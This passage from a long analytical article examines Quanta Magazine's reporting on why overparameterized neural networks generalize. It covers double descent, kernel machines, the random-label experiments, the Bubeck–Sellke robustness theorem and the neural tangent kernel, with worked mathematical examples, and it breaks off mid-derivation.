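# Quanta Magazine on why very large neural networks work: double descent, the neural tangent kernel and the law of robustness

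## What Quanta published and the puzzle behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units (artificial neurons), and puts out another list, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". The parameters are the strengths of the connections between units. Training adjusts them until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. The goal is generalization, which means predicting correctly on data not used in training.

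Very large neural networks generalize well, although classical statistics suggests that a model with far more parameters than training examples will generalize badly. Quanta Magazine, an online publication about mathematics and basic science, covered two lines of research that bear on this puzzle. In *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery of Deep Learning* (11 October 2021), the journalist Anil Ananthaswamy described proofs that idealized, infinitely wide neural networks are equivalent to an older kind of model, the kernel machine. Ananthaswamy wrote that if researchers could extend this equivalence to real networks, it might explain why those networks succeed. *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*, by Mordechai Rorvig (10 February 2022), covered a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, and Mark Sellke, then at Stanford University.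 They proved that a network needs many more parameters than examples to fit those examples smoothly, meaning that a small change to the input changes the output only a little.

### The classical expectation

Rorvig began with two points on a graph. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height where it crosses the vertical axis, which are just enough to make it pass through two points. In general, Quanta Magazine wrote, fitting n points takes a function with n parameters. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including any errors in the data.

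Fitting data exactly becomes a problem when the data contain errors. Suppose the true relation is $y = x$, and five measurements at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$ are alternately too high and too low by half a unit. The recorded values are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. A model with one parameter, a constant, does best by predicting the average, 2.1, everywhere. The best straight line, with two parameters, is $y = x + 0.1$. A fourth-degree polynomial has five parameters and passes through all five points. At $x = 0.5$, where the right answer is 0.5, the constant gives 2.1, the line gives 0.6 and the polynomial gives about −0.3. At $x = 5$, the line gives 5.1 and the polynomial gives 20.5. The polynomial has no error on the training data but is useless just beyond it because it has fitted the measurement errors, which is called overfitting.

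Statisticians express the balance as a sum. Averaged over the possible training sets, the expected squared error of a prediction is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the error that remains because the model is too simple to follow the true relation, as with the constant above. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if someone trained the model on a new set of noisy examples, and high variance is why the polynomial predicts poorly. Noise is the error no model can remove. In the textbook picture, adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so total error falls at first and then rises. "You want to be in the middle," Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine.

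The networks that came to dominate image recognition were very large. By Quanta Magazine's figures, AlexNet, which won an annual image-recognition competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, and VGG, two years later, had more than 130 million. The competition supplied on the order of a million training images, so AlexNet had dozens of parameters per image. Such models are standard examples of overparameterization, which means having more parameters than a model needs to fit its training examples. But comparing the number of parameters with the number of images is only a rough test. The competition used a thousand categories, and a model that had to match an exact target value for every category on every image would face about a billion conditions, more than either network had parameters. The number of parameters needed for an exact fit depends on what the training requires, and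 experiments are a better way to find it than counting parameters and images.

Ananthaswamy and Rorvig described different expectations. In Ananthaswamy's account, surplus parameters should do harm by causing overfitting, and the puzzle is why they don't. Rorvig's puzzle is what the surplus is for, since n parameters are enough to fit n points. Answering one question need not answer the other, because extra parameters could be harmless without being useful, or necessary for some task and still cause overfitting. The worry about overfitting remained when MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that models with up to a trillion parameters still appeared to defy textbook statistics.

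### Gradient descent and kernel machines

Once a model has more parameters than it needs, many settings of those parameters fit the training data exactly, and they can disagree wildly about new data. Which one a network ends up with depends on how people train it. The usual method is gradient descent. The programmer defines a loss, a single number $L(\theta)$ that measures the network's error on the training examples when its parameters are $\theta$. The algorithm computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way:

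$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times. In Quanta Magazine, Ananthaswamy compared the process to a descent through a landscape of hills and valleys towards the lowest point, the global minimum. The loss contains only training examples, so nothing in the formula rewards good predictions on new ones.

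A kernel machine is much easier to analyse. It predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, K(x, x_i).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs, $K$ is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the $\alpha_i$ are weights learned during training. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.

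Ananthaswamy explained kernels through geometry, without a formula. If cats and dogs are plotted by snout size and ear size, there may be no straight line that separates them. Adding features, such as the product of the two sizes, places the animals in a space with more dimensions, where a flat surface may separate them. The useful space can have a vast or even infinite number of dimensions, but a kernel avoids having to compute the animals' coordinates in it. For example, two animals with measurements $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ can each be given the three features $a^2$, $\sqrt{2}\,ab$ and $b^2$. Multiplying matching features and adding the products gives exactly $(aa' + bb')^2$, which can be computed from the original measurements without calculating the three features. The Gaussian kernel does the same for infinitely many features. Ananthaswamy's geometric explanation is accurate, and it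 is probably a better introduction than a formula for readers without the mathematics.

The formula has one weight for each training example, and for a kernel such as the Gaussian the resulting n equations always have a solution when the inputs are all different. Such a kernel machine can therefore fit any labels exactly, including wrong ones, so on the classical view it too should overfit. Belkin's team found in experiments that kernel machines often predict well anyway. An equivalence between networks and kernel machines therefore leaves the puzzle unsolved, but moves it to a model that mathematicians can analyze. Belkin seems to have meant roughly this when he told Quanta Magazine that understanding kernels would provide "a key to open this magic box".

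### Whom Quanta quoted

Ananthaswamy quoted six people and Rorvig four. The affiliations are those that Quanta gave at the time.

| Article | Person | Affiliation | Connection to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mikhail Belkin | University of California, San Diego | Led experiments on kernel machines that generalize without added safeguards |
| 2021 | Bernhard Boser | University of California, Berkeley (emeritus) | Co-invented support vector machines, a class of kernel machines |
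| 2021 | Chiyuan Zhang | Google Research | Ran the 2017 tests of whether networks can fit manipulated data |
| 2021 | Yasaman Bahri | Google Research | Co-wrote a 2017 proof linking infinitely wide networks to kernels before training |
| 2021 | Simon Du | University of Washington | Co-wrote work on when gradient descent reaches the global minimum |
| 2021 | Arthur Jacot | Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne | Presented the neural tangent kernel in 2018 |
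| 2022 | Sébastien Bubeck | Microsoft Research | Proved the theorem with Sellke |
| 2022 | Lenka Zdeborová | Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne | Outside commentator |
| 2022 | Alex Dimakis | University of Texas, Austin | Outside commentator |
| 2022 | Amin Karbasi | Yale University | Outside commentator |

Everyone in the 2021 article had contributed to work it described, but the piece was not one-sided. Zhang said that "some dots" still needed connecting between the idealized networks and practical ones, and admitted to hoping that kernels were not the answer, because a kernel explanation would make things less interesting. In 2022 Rorvig named Sellke but did not quote him, and consulted three people outside the project. Zdeborová and Karbasi praised the result for its generality, and Karbasi also praised its simplicity. Dimakis provided background on overparameterization, according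 to *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022), a notice from WNCG, Dimakis's research group in Texas. None of the three questioned how much the theorem explains, so the 2022 article contained less disagreement than the 2021 one despite having more independent sources.

### Ownership and funding

The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York that funds basic research, launched Quanta Magazine in 2012 and pays for it. According to *About Quanta*, the magazine's staff make every editorial decision, take no part in the foundation's grant-giving, and give no preference to researchers the foundation supports.

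The foundation does have a stake in this subject. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation announced a joint programme with it on the mathematics of deep learning, with $10 million over five years for each of two teams. The membership lists in the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* include Belkin, as a principal investigator, but none of the other nine people in the table. Belkin's team set out to study, among other things, how interpolation can occur together with generalization, which is very nearly the topic of the 2021 article. Ananthaswamy gave Belkin the first and last quotations in that article, and the text does not mention the grant.

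No document shows that the grant influenced the coverage, and Belkin's experiments were reason enough to contact him. Quanta could still easily have added a sentence disclosing the grant. Rorvig's article has no funding note either, but neither programme list contains anything it needed to disclose. Bahri and Zdeborová are listed as principal investigators in a different Simons Foundation collaboration, on the physics of learning, which the foundation launched after both articles appeared.

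### Quanta's coverage before and after

Quanta had featured a candidate explanation four years earlier. *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (Wolchover, 2017) presented the "information bottleneck" theory of Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tishby argued that a network first learns to fit its labels and then, in a longer second phase, discards details of the input that are irrelevant to the label, and that this forgetting enables it to generalize. He and a student, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, had observed the two phases in small networks with 282 connections and 3,000 training inputs, and later in networks with 330,000 connections that learned to read handwritten digits. Wolchover also reported an objection from Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard University, that some very large networks generalize well without a drawn-out second phase. By 2021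 Quanta was calling the idea "controversial" and linking to the criticism.

Quanta featured the kernel result prominently at the end of 2021. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Math and Computer Science* (2021) put it under the heading "Opening AI's Black Box" and kept the essential qualification that the equivalence holds for idealized networks. Quanta Magazine's *Quanta's Most Popular Computer Science Stories of 2021* (2021), a newsletter, included Ananthaswamy's article in a list of five. The description of Quanta's year-end video, which survives as a repost in Lifeboat Foundation's *2021's Biggest Breakthroughs in Math and Computer Science* (2022), begins with researchers who "found a way to idealize deep neural networks using kernel machines". This reverses the logic, because the mathematicians idealized the networks by making them infinitely wide and then found that they were equivalent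 to kernel machines.

Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2022) left out Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. Its section on artificial intelligence covered transformers (the network design behind current language models) and networks that set the parameters of other networks.

Later pieces covered related questions but did not return to the puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), also by Ananthaswamy, described small networks that learned arithmetic on a clock face with 97 numbers. They first memorized their examples and failed on new ones. After a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop the training, they became accurate on new sums too. The article called the old expectation about overfitting "the prevailing wisdom", but applied it to the length of training, not the size of the network. It attributed much of the improvement to regularization, which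 deliberately limits the complexity of what a model can learn. It mentioned neither the kernel result nor double descent, the pattern in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. Belkin, quoted again, warned that such arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks do.

In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Who Builds Big Pictures From Small Details*, Zdeborová said she hoped to find a "thermodynamics of machine learning", a theory that would come after the machines it explains, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. In Quanta's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (April 2025), Elise Cutts traced neural networks back to the study of magnetic alloys and noted that no universal theory of emergence exists. Neither article returned to the question of surplus parameters.

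### Kinds of evidence

The two main articles draw on several kinds of evidence, each stronger on some questions than on others. Experiments on trained models, such as Zhang's and Belkin's, can show that a model fits its examples exactly and still predicts well, but only for the models and data tested, and they do not establish why. Jacot's theorem gives a proven mechanism, but only for infinitely wide networks, which nobody can build. Researchers have to test experimentally how much of it holds for networks of ordinary width.

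Bubeck and Sellke's theorem applies to a broad class of models of finite size, including real neural networks. It sets only a minimum size. Under certain conditions on the data, a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy examples smoothly. The theorem does not show that a model with enough parameters will be smooth or predict well. To connect it to the success of large networks, Rorvig had to rely on Bubeck's expert judgement, which is not part of the proof. "Robustness seems like a prerequisite to generalization," Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, where robustness means the smoothness in the theorem. Rorvig did acknowledge a few lines earlier that it was unclear how necessary robustness is for other things, but the headline omits this caution.

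## Experiments: models that fit their training data exactly and still predict well

### Networks that memorize random labels

One way to find out whether a network can overfit is to train it on data that contain nothing to learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They made a copy in which every photograph had a random label, so that a ship might count as a frog, and trained the same networks on the original and on the copy. These are their results without the usual safeguards against overfitting:

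| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

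With ten categories, guessing gets about 10% right. When trained on true labels, all four networks fit every training photograph and still predicted the labels of new photographs far better than chance. They also fit almost all the random labels, which they must have memorized because the labels bore no relation to the pictures. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fit them all, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. On ImageNet, the collection used in the competition that AlexNet won, a full-size Inception network learned 95.2% of random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

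The network, its size and the training settings were the same for both copies of the data, yet one run produced a useful classifier and the other a lookup table. So an explanation of good prediction that mentions only the network and the training method cannot be complete. Many classical guarantees have this form. They limit the gap between training and test error by the richness of the set $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that a model can represent. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function in the set at matching random labels $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of +1 or −1:

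$$\text{richness of } \mathcal{H} = \underset{s}{\text{average}} \; \max_{f \text{ in } \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)}{n}.$$

A network that can match any labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, the maximum, so the guarantee based on it doesn't limit the test error.

### Explicit and implicit regularization

Engineers normally add explicit regularization. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, dropout disables random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. When Zhang and colleagues removed these, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. They concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization.

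In Quanta Magazine, Ananthaswamy presented the experiment as a test of whether training made the networks incapable of overfitting through implicit regularization, the tendency of a training method to arrive at simpler solutions even though its stated objective does not require them. The networks could still overfit, and Ananthaswamy concluded that "this kind of implicit regularization couldn't be the answer."

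The words "this kind" matter. The experiment rules out the idea that training confines a network to simple functions, because random labels would then have caused high training error, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) spells out. But a training method might be able to fit anything and still tend to find the simplest of the exact fits. Even the simplest exact fit is useless on new images when the labels are random, but it may predict well when they are true. Zhang and colleagues devoted a section to this possibility, which the article left out. A reader who missed the qualifier would probably conclude that they had ruled out implicit regularization altogether.

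Their argument uses linear models, where it is easy to see which exact fit gradient descent finds. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Any parameters with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it exactly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the inputs, so from a start at (0, 0) it can only move in the direction (1, 2), and it stops at $w = (1, 2)$. Of all the exact fits, this one has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), about 2.24, compared with 5 for $w = (5, 0)$. The two fits give different predictions on new data. For inputs (1, 0), $w = (1, 2)$ predicts 1 and $w = (5, 0)$ predicts 5.

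With many examples, let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and $y$ the list of targets. Gradient descent from zero always produces parameters of the form $w = X^\top\alpha$, a weighted sum of the training inputs, and an exact fit then requires

$$XX^\top \alpha = y.$$

If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, this equation has one solution, which is again the exact fit with the smallest norm. The entries of $XX^\top$ are similarities between training examples, so the result is a kernel machine. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularization.

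They also found that preprocessing the digits with wavelets halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions. They called the minimum-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". When they reissued the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, nobody still had an equally clear account of which exact fit training produces in deep networks. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Don Monroe, for the June 2022 Communications of the ACM article *A Deeper Understanding of Deep Learning*, that the search was like looking for a needle in a haystack and that "it also might be that the needle is not there".

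### Kernel machines do it too

Quanta's statement that kernel machines generalize without regularization rests on experiments by Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. They trained kernel machines to fit six real data sets of images, speech and text exactly, and compared them with models whose training they had stopped earlier. Fitting the data exactly did almost no harm. With a Gaussian kernel, the test error on MNIST was 1.24% for the exact fit and 1.21% for the best model stopped early. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the errors were 51.6% and 50.7%, both much higher than the small Inception network's.

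The team also trained on 15,000 MNIST digits after giving a tenth of them random labels. Even a perfect classifier would have an error of about 9% on data corrupted in the same way, since one random label in ten happens to be right. The Gaussian kernel machine fit every wrong label and had an error of 12.2%. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training image, also fits its training data exactly, but its error was 21.2%, so exact fitting does more harm in some methods than in others.

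Belkin, Ma and Mandal also proved that existing theory could not account for this. When labels are noisy, the norm of a Gaussian kernel machine that fits them with some margin grows at least as fast as $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the number of inputs, and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. Most guarantees for kernel machines weaken as the norm grows, so with enough data they put no useful limit on the error. In one artificial data set, adding 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold, while the error stayed at about 1%, the lowest possible. A small norm in absolute terms therefore cannot be the explanation, but having the smallest norm among the exact fits may matter.

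They used "regularization" only for methods that sacrifice some accuracy on the training data, and called a preference among exact fits "inductive bias". By that definition, Quanta's conclusion about implicit regularization is correct even without its qualifier. Belkin was also more guarded in his 2021 survey, *Fit without fear*, than in the magazine. He called kernels a key to deep learning, but added that "the jury is still out" on whether they can conclusively explain generalization in networks.

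### The double descent curve

These kernel machines were far past the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured how test error changes as a model grows towards and past that threshold. They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with a weighted sum of $N$ random wave-shaped features, taking the smallest-norm solution whenever several fitted exactly. As $N$ grew, test error followed the textbook pattern, first falling and then rising. At the threshold, here $N = 10{,}000$, the model had no predictive ability. Beyond it, error fell again and dropped below its earlier minimum. With infinitely many features, the model becomes a Gaussian kernel machine, which predicted better than every finite version.

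They called the pattern double descent. It also appeared in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in networks with one hidden layer. For networks trained on 4,000 digits with ten outputs, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Their explanation is that a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so the simplest exact fit is simpler. In a small demonstration with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm of the fit from about 695 to 159.

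AlexNet and VGG, the networks in Quanta's opening paragraphs, probably had too few parameters to match every output value on ImageNet exactly, and Belkin, Hsu and colleagues suggested that the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide for such networks. But Zhang's random-label result shows that getting nearly all the categories right takes far fewer parameters. Where these networks sit on the curve therefore depends on whether fitting the data means matching every output value or only getting the categories right.

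Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at many widths for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with random errors in 15% of the labels. Test error peaked at widths just large enough to fit the training data. With noisy labels, the test error of a single large network could also fall, rise and fall again during training. On German-to-English translation, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the larger set raised the model size needed to fit the data, bringing it closer to theirs.

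To cover all these cases, they defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They conjectured that test error can peak when this number is close to the number of training examples in use. The conjecture is informal because they had no principled definition of "nearly zero" and could not predict how close the two numbers had to be. The peak was also much smaller without added label errors (on clean CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 showed only a plateau), and stopping training at the best moment usually removed it.

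Neither of Quanta's main articles uses the phrase "double descent", although Ananthaswamy quoted Belkin more than anyone else. Readers learned that statisticians want a model "in the middle" and that huge networks contradict this advice, but not how the two fit together. They could easily have concluded that the classical theory was wrong, although below the threshold it describes these experiments well. The omission is odd because the kernel machine, the subject of Ananthaswamy's article, is at the far end of Belkin's own curve. Monroe's article in Communications of the ACM is shorter but describes both the sharp peak and the recovery. In it, Belkin says that people were "kind of aware that there were two regimes", but that the clean separation was not understood until this work was published in 2019. He also explains that early stopping and explicit regularization mix up the regimes in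 practice.

### A worked example

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose each example has $p$ independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1. The squares of the true weights add up to 5, which is the strength of the signal. A statistician fits the weights to $n$ examples by least squares and takes the smallest-norm solution when there are many. Write $g = p/n$. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that as $p$ and $n$ grow in this ratio, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise approaches

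$$R(g) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g < 1, \\[2ex] 5\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{1}{g-1} & \text{if } g > 1. \end{cases}$$

Above the threshold the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Below it there is only variance.

| Features per example, $g$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | about 10.5 |
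| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | about 4.6 |

At $g = 1$ the formula goes to infinity. Two equations show why. If $a + b = 2$ and $a + 1.1b = 2.1$, then $a = b = 1$. If a small measurement error changes the second target from 2.1 to 2.2, the only exact solution becomes $a = 0$, $b = 2$. The two examples are nearly alike, so the model can match a small difference between their targets only by changing its weights a lot. Near the threshold, a large data set almost always contains some near-duplication of this kind, and there is no other exact fit. With more features there are many exact fits, and the smallest-norm one spreads the effect of the noise across all the features. But this fit is biased, because $n$ examples give information about the true weights in only $n$ of the $p$ possible directions.

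The example also shows how more data can hurt. With 100 features and 50 training examples, the formula, treated as an approximation, gives an excess error of 3.5. The error rises to about 10.5 with 91 examples and falls to 1 with 200.

Error can fall a second time without the largest model being the best. Here the error past the peak falls to about 3.5 near $g = 1.8$, then climbs towards 5, the error from always predicting zero. The model with half as many features as examples has a lower error than any model past the peak. Below the threshold the error only rises, because this model already includes every relevant feature. A first descent requires small models that leave some out. Hastie and colleagues found other cases in which very large models perform best. If each feature is a noisy view of a few hidden factors, every additional feature gives more information about those factors, and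 error can keep falling as the model grows. They consider this case closer to what people observe in neural networks.

Ridge regression regularizes the fit by adding a penalty on the norm. In the example above, it predicts better than the exact fit at every value of $g$ if the penalty is well chosen. When the model lacks some relevant features, the best ridge result comes at around $g = 1$, where the unpenalized fit is worst. With hidden factors and a very large model, the best penalty shrinks to zero. Quanta's phrase "without any need for regularization" fairly describes Belkin's data sets, but it is not a general rule.

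### Is there really a puzzle?

Some researchers think the surprise comes from measuring complexity badly. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments on methods other than deep networks in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. In the forest experiment, the horizontal axis first counted the leaves of a single tree and then, once that tree fit the data, the number of trees. Increasing either one alone gave an ordinary curve with no second descent. The peak appeared at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move it by switching earlier.

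For regression, they proved that the smallest-norm fit with $p > n$ is identical to compressing the $p$ features into $n$ combinations, without using the targets, and then fitting $n$ weights. Extra features improve the combinations but add no fitted weights. When they measured model size by the effective number of parameters used on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

For trees this seems to me a decisive criticism of the original graph.

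For regression it is closer to a redescription, since adding features in the ordinary way still produces the peak in test error. The effective number of parameters also depends on the data and the fitting method, so it can't be determined from a model's size alone. Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied a similar measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training data but fell on the test data.

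Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to neural networks, and that existing theory can explain it. Wilson traces the effect back about three decades, to the physicist Manfred Opper, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from 1989. To show that the effect is not limited to neural networks, Wilson presents the same curve in a ResNet-18 and in a linear model. The existing theory includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit test error by the training error plus a penalty for how far the trained model departs from expectations fixed in advance. Past the threshold, larger models fit the training data about equally well but are more compressible, so the penalty can shrink as the parameter count grows.

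This is compatible with Zhang's experiments because they undermine guarantees based on everything a network could represent, while Wilson's guarantees depend on the solution that training found. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) gives some evidence for the approach. Among models with nearly zero training loss, effective dimensionality (roughly, the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine) tracked generalization well, even though it was calculated from training data alone. It remains unexplained why gradient descent finds compressible solutions so reliably. Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in a 2019 blog post, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, that gradient descent finds good exact fits "for reasons we don't yet understand".

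Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn't* summarizes a Bayesian account by Nicholas Polson of Chicago Booth and Vadim Sokolov of George Mason University. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to parameter values before seeing the data, then scores a model by the probability it gave to the observed data. Both a straight-line rule and a cubic can produce the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, but the cubic scores lower because it spread its probability over many more possible sequences. A large model can still score higher than a smaller one if its starting assumptions keep its complex features small.

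The blog post by Nakkiran and colleagues illustrates how much those assumptions matter. They fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few noisy points by gradient descent, and it followed the true curve closely. A reader pointed out that their formula scaled the polynomials in a way that favoured low degrees. With equal scaling, the high-degree fit overfitted badly. The team confirmed this but noted that the result was still better than a fit near the threshold. Polson and Sokolov mainly analyse simpler models of this sort and have only sketched an extension to deep networks.

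Double descent may matter little for the largest current models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and similar practices suppress it. The paper also credits double descent with prompting a useful re-examination of basic ideas about deep learning. Research on it continued in 2026, with *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) on the models behind many image generators and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) on the theory. For language models, the absence of a peak in error is weak evidence either way, because a model whose training ends well short of an exact fit never reaches the interpolation threshold.

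## Theorems about infinitely wide networks: the neural tangent kernel

A deep network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and the experiments don't show which of these fits gradient descent finds. Mathematicians can derive the exact answer in one idealized case, where the hidden layers (those between input and output) have infinitely many neurons and the connections have a particular scale. Ananthaswamy's 2021 article in Quanta Magazine traced the result back to 1994, when Radford Neal, now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, asked what happens to a network with one hidden layer as that layer grows without limit.

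### Random networks and Gaussian processes

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \, \sigma(b_j \cdot x),$$

where $b_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$, $a_j$ is the weight out of it, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as $\max(0, z)$. Before training, all the weights are random. The output is then a sum of many independent random terms, so for large $m$ it follows a bell curve. Outputs at two different inputs are correlated because both inputs pass through the same neurons. Neal showed that an infinitely wide network of this kind is a random draw from a Gaussian process.

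A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel gives the covariance between each pair. Quanta called the process "a well-known kernel function", which confuses the distribution with the kernel that specifies it. The difference matters for Yasaman Bahri's next remark, that one can calculate predictions analytically. The calculation starts from the whole distribution, keeps only the functions that agree with the training data, and averages their predictions.

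In 2017 two groups, including Bahri's, extended the equivalence to networks with many hidden layers. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that the resulting kernel machine matches a network in which only the last layer learns and the others keep their random weights. Quanta rightly noted that this result did not yet describe the usual kind of training.

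### The kernel that governs training

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, dealt with training in all the layers. Their kernel compares how the outputs at two inputs respond to each parameter:

$$K(x, x') = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p} \, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at $x$ and $x'$. If it is large, a training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. For the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is just the input, so the kernel never changes. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the current parameters, so the kernel is random at the start and changes as the network learns.

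Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications disappear at infinite width. The starting kernel converges to a fixed formula, whatever the random draw, and stays there throughout any fixed period of training. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ causes both effects. With 10,000 neurons, the factor is 1/100, so each weight has a gradient of about 1/100 and moves by about that much. Each movement changes the output by about 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000, and 10,000 such changes add up to about 1. The output can therefore change as much as training requires while every neuron stays within about 1% of where it began.

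Quanta described these small movements correctly but called them "a key assumption", when they are a consequence of the scaling. The article also named only the network's architecture as determining the kernel, but the variance of the starting weights matters too. It correctly said that the limiting kernel does not depend on the training data.

The 2018 proof took the layer widths to infinity one at a time and covered only a finite training time. Arora and colleagues removed both restrictions for networks that use $\max(0, z)$. They proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained finite network predicts almost the same value as the kernel machine at any given test input.

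### Why a fixed kernel makes training linear

Let $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on training example $i$, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each parameter at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt} = -\sum_j e_j \, \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

The error on example $i$ changes because the parameters do. Multiplying each parameter's rate of change by its effect on $f(x_i)$, and adding up, gives

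$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, e_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -He,$$

where $H$ is the table of kernel values between training examples. This holds for any network, but normally $H$ changes during training and the equation is hard to solve. If $H$ is fixed, the equation is linear. The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of $H$ (the directions that $H$ only stretches), and a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$.

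Take two training examples with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and starting errors (1, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The starting errors are half of each, so

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3t}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

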